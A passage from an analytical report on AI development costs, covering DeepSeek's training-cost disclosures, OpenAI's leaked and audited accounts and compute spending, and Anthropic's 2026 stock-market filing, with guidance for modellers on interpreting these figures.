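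Other coverage attached the number to the wrong model. McKenna (2025) wrote in Fortune's *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of the reported cost of o1. Both the time and the cost were for V3, and DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1. The same article included a correction from Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, who quoted DeepSeek's list of exclusions and called the $6 million figure for R1 wildly misleading. Baker thought a $6 million run could produce such a model only if the company had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, but he gave no calculation for that amount.

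### Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending

The most detailed outside estimate came four days after the crash from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They put the cost of buying the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

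Most readers can't check the chip count, because Patel and colleagues refer them for details to a model that SemiAnalysis sells. By their count, only about 20,000 of the 50,000 chips were H800s or H100s, and DeepSeek still had many H20s, another chip for the Chinese market, on order. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which used some of them for trading. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but described this only as "my understanding". Patel and colleagues rejected his claim.

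The SemiAnalysis estimate is compatible with a statement by Zhao and colleagues that "policy and regulatory constraints" had limited DeepSeek to just over two thousand chips. They were describing one network, designed for up to 16,384 chips, and a company can own several clusters.

Some journalists then made the opposite mistake. TechSpot presented SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate as a claim about DeepSeek's "true costs", in contrast to the $5.576 million, but the estimate is for the purchase price of all the servers. Their 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and training V3 would use 0.6% of those hours. At the estimated $32,000 per chip, the amortised cost of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours is about $3.3 million before electricity, which is less than DeepSeek reported.

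SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree less than their language suggests. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure "wrong" as the cost of V3, but accepted it as the chip cost of the pretraining run. Epoch AI defended it as the cost of the run and noted that its own estimates left out experiments and staff.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, with the version of its paper that appeared in *Nature*. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) again assumes $2 per H800-hour:

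| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The two large entries match the reported schedule of 512 chips running for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. The total covers only the training done on top of V3. The table leaves out the work DeepSeek did with older A100 chips to prepare the method on a smaller model.

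The FLOP check is much weaker for R1-Zero than for V3. In reinforcement learning, the amount of computation depends on how many answers the model writes at each training step. Before DeepSeek published its figures, Epoch AI guessed about 65,000 answers per step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero. To do that in the reported 101,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at 85% of their 8-bit peak, which isn't realistic. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step for a smaller model trained in a similar way. If R1-Zero also used 512, and Epoch AI's other assumptions hold, its training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at a utilisation of just over 1%. That is at the bottom of the 1–10% range that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning in their appendix. The reported hours are therefore possible, but a figure several times lower would also have passed the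 check.

Epoch AI had estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, 3.4 times the figure DeepSeek later gave. Patel and colleagues had suggested that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 used because doing so would reveal that it had more chips than people thought. If the published figures are right, R1 needed only a quarter of the cluster used for V3.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Other outlets used the $294,000 in faulty comparisons. CTV News compared it with Sam Altman's statement that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI much more than $100 million. DeepSeek's equivalent of foundational training is V3, so the comparison should include V3's cost, which brings the total to at least $5.87 million. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model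 training costs pour cold water* went further and used the $294,000 to dismiss a projection by Anthropic's chief executive that future models could cost $100 billion.

### Later disclosures

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026 in two sizes. According to Gizchina, DeepSeek had not disclosed which chips it trained V4 on, so outsiders can't repeat the V3 check, but they can still estimate the FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters for the larger model, V4-Pro, and 13 billion for V4-Flash. The Decoder reports that they were trained on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, respectively. The usual rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro, three times as much as V3, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash. At V3's speed and price, pretraining would cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and $4 million for V4-Flash. The actual costs could be quite different, because DeepSeek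 may have used chips with a different speed and price.

A final-run figure also omits expenses such as failed training runs. Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said that DeepSeek had a relatively serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to different chips. By April 2026, the company was seeking outside investment, partly to train larger models and keep its staff.

Information about other Chinese developers' training runs is patchy. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a training cost of $0.213 per token for Step-3, a model from the Shanghai company StepFun. The same table row lists 20 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to more than $4 trillion, so the unit must be wrong. Two other Chinese developers have published their total research spending in stock-market prospectuses, but those totals don't give the cost of a single run.

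### Using the figure in a model

Modelers can use the V3 figure for the rental cost of a successful final training run, for a model of this size and design, by an experienced team in late 2024. It is safer to enter the 2.788 million chip-hours and choose a price per chip-hour separately. At $3 the run costs $8.4 million, and at the $5.52 implied by the AI Index figure for Llama 3.1 405B it costs $15.4 million. At equal prices, Llama's run costs 11 times as much as V3's, although comparing the AI Index's $170 million for Llama with DeepSeek's $5.6 million gives a ratio of 30.

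DeepSeek has not published V3's research compute, and ratios from other studies give only a rough idea of it. Multiplying the reported $5.6 million by 1.2 to 4, the range from Cottier and colleagues, gives $7 million to $22 million. If V3's final run was a tenth to a quarter of research compute spending, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the total was $22 million to $56 million.

The figure also understates what a newcomer would need to spend. Buying the 2,048-chip cluster would cost $66 million at $32,000 per chip. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 people, who would cost $15 million a year even at an average of $100,000 each. A government that budgeted the $5.576 million given in *Buy versus Build an LLM* would have no money to buy the chips or pay the staff.

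*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes more broadly from V3 that the high training costs of earlier models "were not technically necessary". The chip-hours show that a cheap final run can produce a strong model, but not how much research DeepSeek needed to find the design, or how much of that research built on other companies' expensive work. Developers who copy V3's published methods can skip some of that research, so DeepSeek's research bill, if it became public, would probably overstate what they need to spend.

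## OpenAI's spending: leaked accounts and outside estimates

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's total spending than about the cost of any single training run, whereas DeepSeek published the cost of a final training run but not its research compute. OpenAI had not published its accounts by November 2026, but journalists have obtained investor documents, records of its spending at Microsoft, and figures from its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Their figures for inference spending differ by a factor of two.

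### Epoch AI's breakdown of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research compute and $1.8 billion to inference. Nearly all of it was rent, because OpenAI owned few chips. The totals are based on the investor documents of September 2024, which journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research" computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion.

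Without the doubling, the total is $5.8 billion, close to the $5.6 billion from earlier press reports cited in Villpress' *OpenAI Leaked Documents Reveal the Scale of Its Payments to Microsoft*. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total is $7.8 billion. The audited accounts are consistent with any of these totals. They list $7.81 billion for all research and development in 2024, including salaries, so $5 billion of research compute would leave $2.8 billion for staff, data and everything else.

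Epoch AI then estimated the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The window starts a few months late because models come out some time after their training. The largest run by far was GPT-4.5. For this model, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It therefore multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price:

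| Input for GPT-4.5 | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The middle values give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range is about $170 million to $900 million, or a factor of 2.3 either side of the middle estimate. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, would give a wider range of $130 million to $1.19 billion.

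The other final runs were much cheaper. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $70 million at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. It assumed that reasoning models such as o1 and o3 used 1–30% as much compute as the model they were built on. Its range for the video generator Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100, but even the top would cost only about $140 million. The final runs total about $480 million, and GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four-fifths of that.

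### The ratio of research compute to final runs

Dividing $5 billion by $480 million gives about 10, so OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar it spent on the final run of a released model.

Most of the uncertainty in this ratio comes from the cost of GPT-4.5. The ratio goes from about 5 to 19 across the 90% range for that model, with the other runs held at $90 million. The guess about amortisation matters less: the ratio is 8 if the $1 billion was the whole cost and 12.5 if OpenAI spread it over three years. The broader finding that experiments cost more than final runs is much more certain. Final runs would have to have cost $2.5 billion, five times the estimate, to account for even half of research compute. Denain and Wu did the same calculation for two smaller Chinese developers and got ratios of 4.4 for MiniMax and 8.1 for Z.ai.

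A modeller who uses the final run as "the cost of a new model" will therefore underestimate OpenAI's 2024 costs by a factor of about 10. This can reverse a conclusion about profits. OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $1.05 billion that year, enough to pay for the final runs twice but only about a fifth of research compute. A financial model that included only the final runs would show that OpenAI could fund its next generation of models itself.

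The ratio depends on which models a company releases, so it shouldn't be applied as a markup to every run. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5, that run would have counted as research, and the ratio would have been above 50 with the same spending. Fast growth also raises the ratio, because some of each year's research is for larger models that come out later.

### The audited accounts for 2024 and 2025

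In June 2026 the independent journalist Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts, along with what Microsoft charged the company:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Of which Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | – |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
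| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | – |

Zitron writes that the Financial Times independently verified the documents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that people familiar with the numbers confirmed them to the newspaper. The line items add up, and the revenue matches other reports. These are probably the most reliable figures on OpenAI's spending, but they came out without the notes that would explain what each line includes.

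The "eightfold" increase in the headlines is in the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which went from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. That loss includes the effect of a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, around the time the company converted to a for-profit. Because the charge was not spending on chips or staff, the operating loss, which rose 2.4-fold, is the better number for a model of AI development.

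The accounts don't list training or inference separately. TechSpot suggested that research and development "likely" reflects training and that cost of revenue "likely" reflects inference. But research and development also includes researchers' pay, and cost of revenue can include things other than chips.

Microsoft's charges are more useful because Microsoft mainly sells OpenAI computing. If nearly all of the $10.59 billion it charged for research and development was for computing, OpenAI spent at least about $10 billion on research compute in 2025. The total is probably higher, since OpenAI also rented computing from other companies.

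That is more than outsiders had estimated. Epoch AI had worked with a projection of about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) later put OpenAI's total cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, including about $8 billion for research and development. Microsoft alone charged more than either amount. The share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft could explain part of the difference in the totals, but it is unlikely to be booked as research. The $8 billion therefore looks about a quarter too low, or more.

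Epoch AI checked its total against the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses, which OpenAI says grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Converting the power into chips gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Converting the $16.3 billion into chips at market rental prices gives 1.64 million. The agreement is good evidence that the bill was not $8 billion or $30 billion, but it doesn't rule out smaller differences. A bill of $20 billion, for example, would give about 2 million chips, which is within the range.

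The 2025 figures also suggest that the ratio of spending on research compute to spending on final training runs is unstable. Research compute spending roughly doubled, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI's final runs still cost about $500 million in total, the ratio was above 20. That ratio is a guess, because nobody has published a full estimate of those runs, but the 2024 ratio may not be a reliable basis for forecasts.

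### Conflicting figures for inference

Before the audited accounts came out, Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, had published a different leak, which gave OpenAI's quarterly spending on inference at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The amounts were about twice those in earlier press reports:

| $ billion | 2024 | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, from investor documents | 1.8–2.0 | – | – |
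| Cost of revenue | 2.65 (audited) | 2.5 (press report) | 7.5 (audited) |
| Inference on Azure, from leaked records | 3.77 | 5.02 | 8.67 in nine months |

Zitron described the Azure figures as nearly triple what others had reported, but he was comparing seven quarters of Azure spending with six quarters of press figures. Over the same six quarters, the Azure total is $8.8 billion, just under double the $4.5 billion reported in the press.

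The audited accounts fit the lower figure for the first half of 2025. At $2.5 billion, cost of revenue was 58% of the $4.3 billion in revenue reported for those months. That leaves $5 billion of the year's total for the second half, or 57% of the remaining revenue. The Azure records are harder to reconcile with the accounts, because they show nine months of inference on Azure alone costing more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue for the year.

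Both sets of figures could be right if OpenAI books some inference as research. Microsoft's charges outside research and development totaled $6.6 billion in 2025, so at least $2 billion of the $8.67 billion would have to have been booked as research. If the fourth quarter was like the third, the amount booked as research would be about $5.7 billion, more than half of what Microsoft charged for research.

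This is plausible, because developers run models to produce synthetic data, test new versions and generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and a cloud provider could easily record all of it as inference. OpenAI's own staff also use the models heavily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises an October 2026 finding that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. But no published document confirms how OpenAI books this work, and the Azure records could also be wrong or include something else.

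Modellers face large uncertainty about OpenAI's split between research and inference. Research made up 62% of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025, based on Microsoft's charges. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split between research and inference. If the Azure figures are right and the fourth quarter matched the third, everything other than inference made up under 30% of Microsoft's charges.

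None of these figures includes what Microsoft spends to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this could take up to about a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from those customers and paid none of the cost. A model of worldwide inference demand needs to add this computing, but a model of OpenAI's finances should leave it out.

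### Three gross margins

The same confusion affects OpenAI's gross margin, which modellers often use to get from revenue to the cost of inference. There are three versions:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Compute margin", paying users only | 52% (end of year) | 70% (October) |
| Gross margin from the audited accounts | 28% | 43% |
| "Adjusted" gross margin | 40% | 33% |

The compute margin, an internal OpenAI measure reported by The Information, counts only the cost of running models for paying users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so a modeller who assumes that inference costs 30% of revenue will leave out a great deal of computing.

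The adjusted margin comes from another set of leaked documents, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The margin implies a cost of $8.8 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion in 2024. This matches the fourfold rise in inference costs reported in the same documents. The reported reason for the rise was that OpenAI had to buy expensive computing at short notice when demand exceeded its expectations. The audited cost of revenue rose only 2.8-fold.

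According to one leak, serving users became less profitable in 2025, but according to the audited accounts it became more profitable. The published reports don't explain what OpenAI adjusted. The audited margin is safer to use for past years, but if OpenAI books part of the cost of free users outside cost of revenue, the adjusted margin may better reflect the full cost of inference. Epoch AI's outside estimate gave a similar margin of about 30%, based on $4 billion of inference costs and $6 billion of revenue.

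### How far earlier reports missed

The accounts closely match earlier reporting on revenue. Fortune (2025), citing documents that The Wall Street Journal had obtained, reported in November that OpenAI expected $13 billion in sales that year. The audited figure was within 1% of that.

The same documents showed expected spending of about $22 billion and a net loss of $9 billion. Actual costs were 55% higher, and the operating loss was 2.3 times the expected net loss. Most likely, someone mislabelled a cash burn forecast as a loss. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. The Decoder lists $9 billion as OpenAI's cash burn forecast for 2025 at around that time and puts the eventual burn at $8 billion, so the forecast would have been fairly accurate.

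Cash burn is a poor guide to how much computing a company uses. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, and a bill uses none until it is paid. OpenAI, for example, owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. Villpress also relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI covered most of its training with credits from Microsoft but paid for inference largely in cash. Training paid for with credits hardly appears in cash burn, although it uses as many chips as any other training.

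Estimating OpenAI's revenue from Microsoft's share of it produced a bigger error. The Azure records show that Microsoft received $493.8 million from OpenAI in 2024. Dividing this by the agreed 20% gives revenue of at least $2.47 billion, a third less than the audited $3.7 billion. The likely reason, which The Decoder explained at the time, is that the leaked payments were what remained after subtracting the roughly 20% of certain sales that Microsoft owes OpenAI. Zitron had called the result a minimum, but it still made him doubt that OpenAI could reach $13 billion in 2025, which the accounts he later published show it did.

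Losses reported through Microsoft caused a similar problem. *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, also from Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, inferred a net loss of about $12 billion for one quarter of 2025 and questioned how operations could have cost over $15 billion in three months. Operations may well have cost less than that, since OpenAI's operating costs averaged $8.5 billion a quarter that year, and the $41.55 billion charge shows that much of a net loss can be unrelated to operations.

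### Spending in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified on 5 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. That is about three times its bill for 2025. Spending in 2017 was about $30 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026), which implies average growth of 2.3-fold a year over nine years. Court testimony carries more weight than an interview, but this was a forecast made with eight months of the year left. Epoch AI later described it as a commitment, which is a stronger claim than Reuters reported.

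The leaked plans from early 2026 are roughly consistent with Brockman's figure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI intended to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, which would leave $18 billion for inference. It also expected $30 billion in revenue and gross margins of at least 52% in the coming years, so serving users should cost no more than about $14 billion. Both sources reflect OpenAI's own planning, so they are not independent.

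These plans change quickly. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in cash in 2026. By the third quarter of 2025 that forecast had risen to $17 billion, and by early 2026 to $25 billion. Over the same period, the forecast cash burn for 2027 rose from $20 billion to $57 billion, while the forecast for 2030 stayed at positive cash flow of around $40 billion. A modeller who uses a spending forecast from these documents should allow for it to double within a year.

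The newest results are for the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. Adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion. This excludes share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. If OpenAI made no other adjustments, its total costs were about $23.5 billion, more than two-thirds of what it spent in all of 2025.

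Reports on the quarter don't give the share of this that went on computing. Microsoft's charges alone were half of OpenAI's costs in 2025. If computing made up the same share in the third quarter of 2026, it came to about $12 billion, or $47 billion at an annual rate. That makes $50 billion for the year plausible, though the share could easily have changed. A November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* likewise puts growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year.

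Two other figures from 2026 are easy to misuse. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, according to *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026). The $10.1 billion loss for the second quarter is an operating loss, not cash burn, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of a sudden collapse. OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, a recent rate of sales scaled up to a full year. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion. Dividing the year's compute bill by the annualised figure would understate the cost of computing relative to sales.

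OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but the filing is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic's filing is public, so its accounts come with the explanatory notes that OpenAI's still lack.

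## Anthropic's stock-market filing and two Chinese prospectuses

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in a Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The accounts give Anthropic's total computing bill, which outsiders had known only from leaks. But the accounts combine training and inference costs in one line, so modellers still have to estimate the split. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published separate figures for research compute and inference when they listed their shares in January 2026.

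### What Anthropic reported

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.39 | 4.585 | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 2.4 | 7.33 | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Operating profit or loss | −2.98 | −8.06 | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue ÷ compute | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Audited | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to the company-research firm Sacra. The table splits the first-half figure into quarters using the reported ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter. The exact quarterly revenue figures come from Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*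 (2026).

Only the annual accounts are audited. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the results for the first nine months of 2026, which include the compute figures journalists quote most, are unaudited. Anthropic added the third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November. Because false statements carry legal penalties, even these unaudited figures are stronger evidence than a leak. But the SEC does not vouch for them, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed". By 17 November, Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so anyone using the figures should note which version they came from.

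The $7.33 billion for 2025 became public before the filing did. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, took it from Reuters, whose reporter had reviewed a draft. It fits the later figures well. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports growth rates and ratios from the filing that imply about $2.05 billion for the third quarter. The fourth-quarter figure is therefore between those for the quarters before and after it, as expected for a company growing this fast.

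Anthropic's net losses, $42 billion in 2025 and $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, are almost useless for modelling AI development because, like OpenAI's, they consist mostly of accounting charges on financing that converts into shares. The operating result is more useful, but it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter of 2026 for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

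### Whether the filing separates training from inference

Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 equals its revenue of $4.585 billion minus operating expenses of $12.65 billion, so its income statement has no separate cost of revenue like the one in OpenAI's accounts. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that the compute figures cover both training new models and serving customers.

Anthropic does seem to give a rough split elsewhere in the filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports for Tom's Hardware that, according to the S-1, most of the first-half compute bill went to research and development and less than a third was "estimated" to serve customers. A third of $8.945 billion is $2.98 billion, so the gross margin would be at least 82% if compute were the only cost counted.

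Two other reports put the margin at 85%: Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, from The Information, and 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis staff on 27 October. An 85% margin on first-half revenue would leave $2.4 billion for inference, or 27% of the compute line, which is consistent with Downing's report. However, all three reports may rest on one estimate, and they disagree on who made it. Downing attributes the split to the filing, while 许 describes the 85% as SemiAnalysis's own measure.

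Data on electrical power offers a rough check. According to the SemiAnalysis discussion, Anthropic's annual inference revenue per megawatt rose from about $16 million in 2025 to more than $60 million. If costs are 15% of that, for a margin of 85%, each megawatt costs about $9 million a year. Epoch AI's figures for a typical one-gigawatt data centre are $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, which comes to $8.5 million per megawatt a year if the hardware lasts five years. But Anthropic has mostly rented its computing from companies that add their own profit. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025, divided by the average capacity it used, comes to about $13 million per megawatt a year. At that price, Anthropic's margin would be about 78%. A margin between 78% and 85% is therefore plausible, if SemiAnalysis is right about the megawatts.

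The estimate could also leave out some inference. OpenAI's internal "compute margin" counted only paying users and was far higher than the gross margin in its audited accounts. If Anthropic's serving share likewise covers only paying customers, some of the computing that appears to be research is actually inference for free users and Anthropic's own staff. That error could be acceptable in a model of the company's profits, but it would make a model of total inference demand come out too low.

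### Why revenue divided by compute is not a gross margin

Commentators often quote Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It is tempting to turn the $2.08 into a margin of 52% (1 − 1/2.08). That treats all research compute as a cost of serving customers. A gross margin should count only the part of the bill that goes on inference:

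**gross margin on compute = 1 − (share of compute used for serving ÷ revenue per dollar of compute)**

The result depends heavily on the share:

| Share of compute that serves customers | Margin, Q2 2026 | Margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 42% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |
| One third | 84% | 81% |
| One quarter | 88% | 85% |

The first row is a minimum if serving customers costs little besides computing. Before the filing, 22V Research (2026) had listed Anthropic's margins and cost structure as a core concern for investors, and PitchBook (2026) had used compute data to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That is lower than the margin would have been if Anthropic had used every chip for customers and none for research. PitchBook may have counted research computing as a cost of serving customers, overestimated the compute bill, or included other costs.

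Revenue per dollar of compute can also change when the cost of serving a request does not. If Anthropic halved its research, the ratio would jump, but each answer would cost as much as before. Strauss and O'Reilly also explain that Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. They compare this to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% and compute costs only 64%, partly because customers filled capacity that Anthropic was already paying for.

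The opposite happened in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47% and compute costs rose 77%. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, quotes the amended filing's explanation that $5.0 billion of the compute was bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Anthropic didn't say how much more. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and revenue per dollar of compute would have been 2.07, almost exactly the same as in the second quarter. The second quarter probably included some expensive short-term compute too, so this may not be the whole explanation. But higher chip prices could account for most of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute, with no change in how efficiently Anthropic uses the chips.

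For the same reason, Anthropic's computing probably grew by less than the 77% increase in its spending between the two quarters. A modeller who converts its bill into chip-hours at one rental price will overestimate that growth.

### How accurate the leaks were

The filing offers a rare chance to compare leaked figures with audited ones. Epoch AI had broken down Anthropic's 2025 spending using reports in The Information. In December 2025, the publication's sources gave the company's "optimistic" projections, including revenue of $4.5 billion, training costs of $4.1 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI inferred that the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went on inference. It estimated total expenses by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to the revenue.

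| 2025, $ billion | From leaks | From the filing | Filing compared with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 4.585 | +2% |
| Training | 4.1 | not separate | – |
| Inference | 2.7 | not separate | – |
| All compute | 6.8 | 7.33 | +8% |
| Everything else | 2.9 | 5.32 | +83% |
| Total expenses | 9.7 | 12.65 | +30% |

The leaks were very accurate on revenue and good on compute, where the error was 8%. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in any outside estimate of a large training run. Such a small error also makes it unlikely that the leaked training figure covered only final training runs, because the leaked total would then have had to include the other compute elsewhere.

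The total for compute doesn't confirm how the leaks divided it. If the $4.1 billion for training was right, inference and other infrastructure cost $3.2 billion, and the gross margin was about 30%. If the $2.7 billion for inference was right, the rest of compute cost $4.6 billion, and the gross margin was 41%. Both leaked amounts could also be wrong, with errors that cancel out. For a model of 2025, a gross margin of 30–41% is a sensible starting range.

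Most of the error in total expenses lies outside compute. The leaked loss was an EBITDA figure, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and companies often exclude share-based pay from it too. The audited operating loss of $8.06 billion also excludes interest and income tax, but it includes depreciation, amortisation and share-based pay. Epoch AI's total was therefore too low at least partly because it combined an EBITDA loss with ordinary revenue, so The Information's sources were not necessarily wrong. Epoch AI warned that its estimates for Anthropic were "somewhat speculative" because secondhand reports leave the accounting unclear.

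Margins of 30–41% in 2025 and around 80% in the first half of 2026 can both be right. At a 40% margin, Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue, and at 85% it spent 15 cents, a fourfold improvement. SemiAnalysis's figures for inference revenue per megawatt also improved almost fourfold. The speakers attributed the improvement to better hardware, more efficient software and more capable models. SemiAnalysis is a source for both the 85% margin and the megawatt figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate sources.

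Other leaks show that past revenue is much easier to report accurately than future commitments. Anthropic showed investors $16.8 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026, within 1% of the amount it later filed. The draft that Reuters reviewed in September listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade with six partners. Parekh puts the commitments in the public filing, made a month later, at about $800 billion. Neither total is an annual cost. According to the draft, Anthropic could cancel some of the deals, but about 80% of the $518 billion was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of usage.

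### Cloud sales and leased equipment

Even audited figures can be hard to compare if companies record the same activity differently. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer its Claude models to their own customers. A developer can book such a sale gross, recording everything the customer paid as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, or net, recording as revenue only what remains after that cut.

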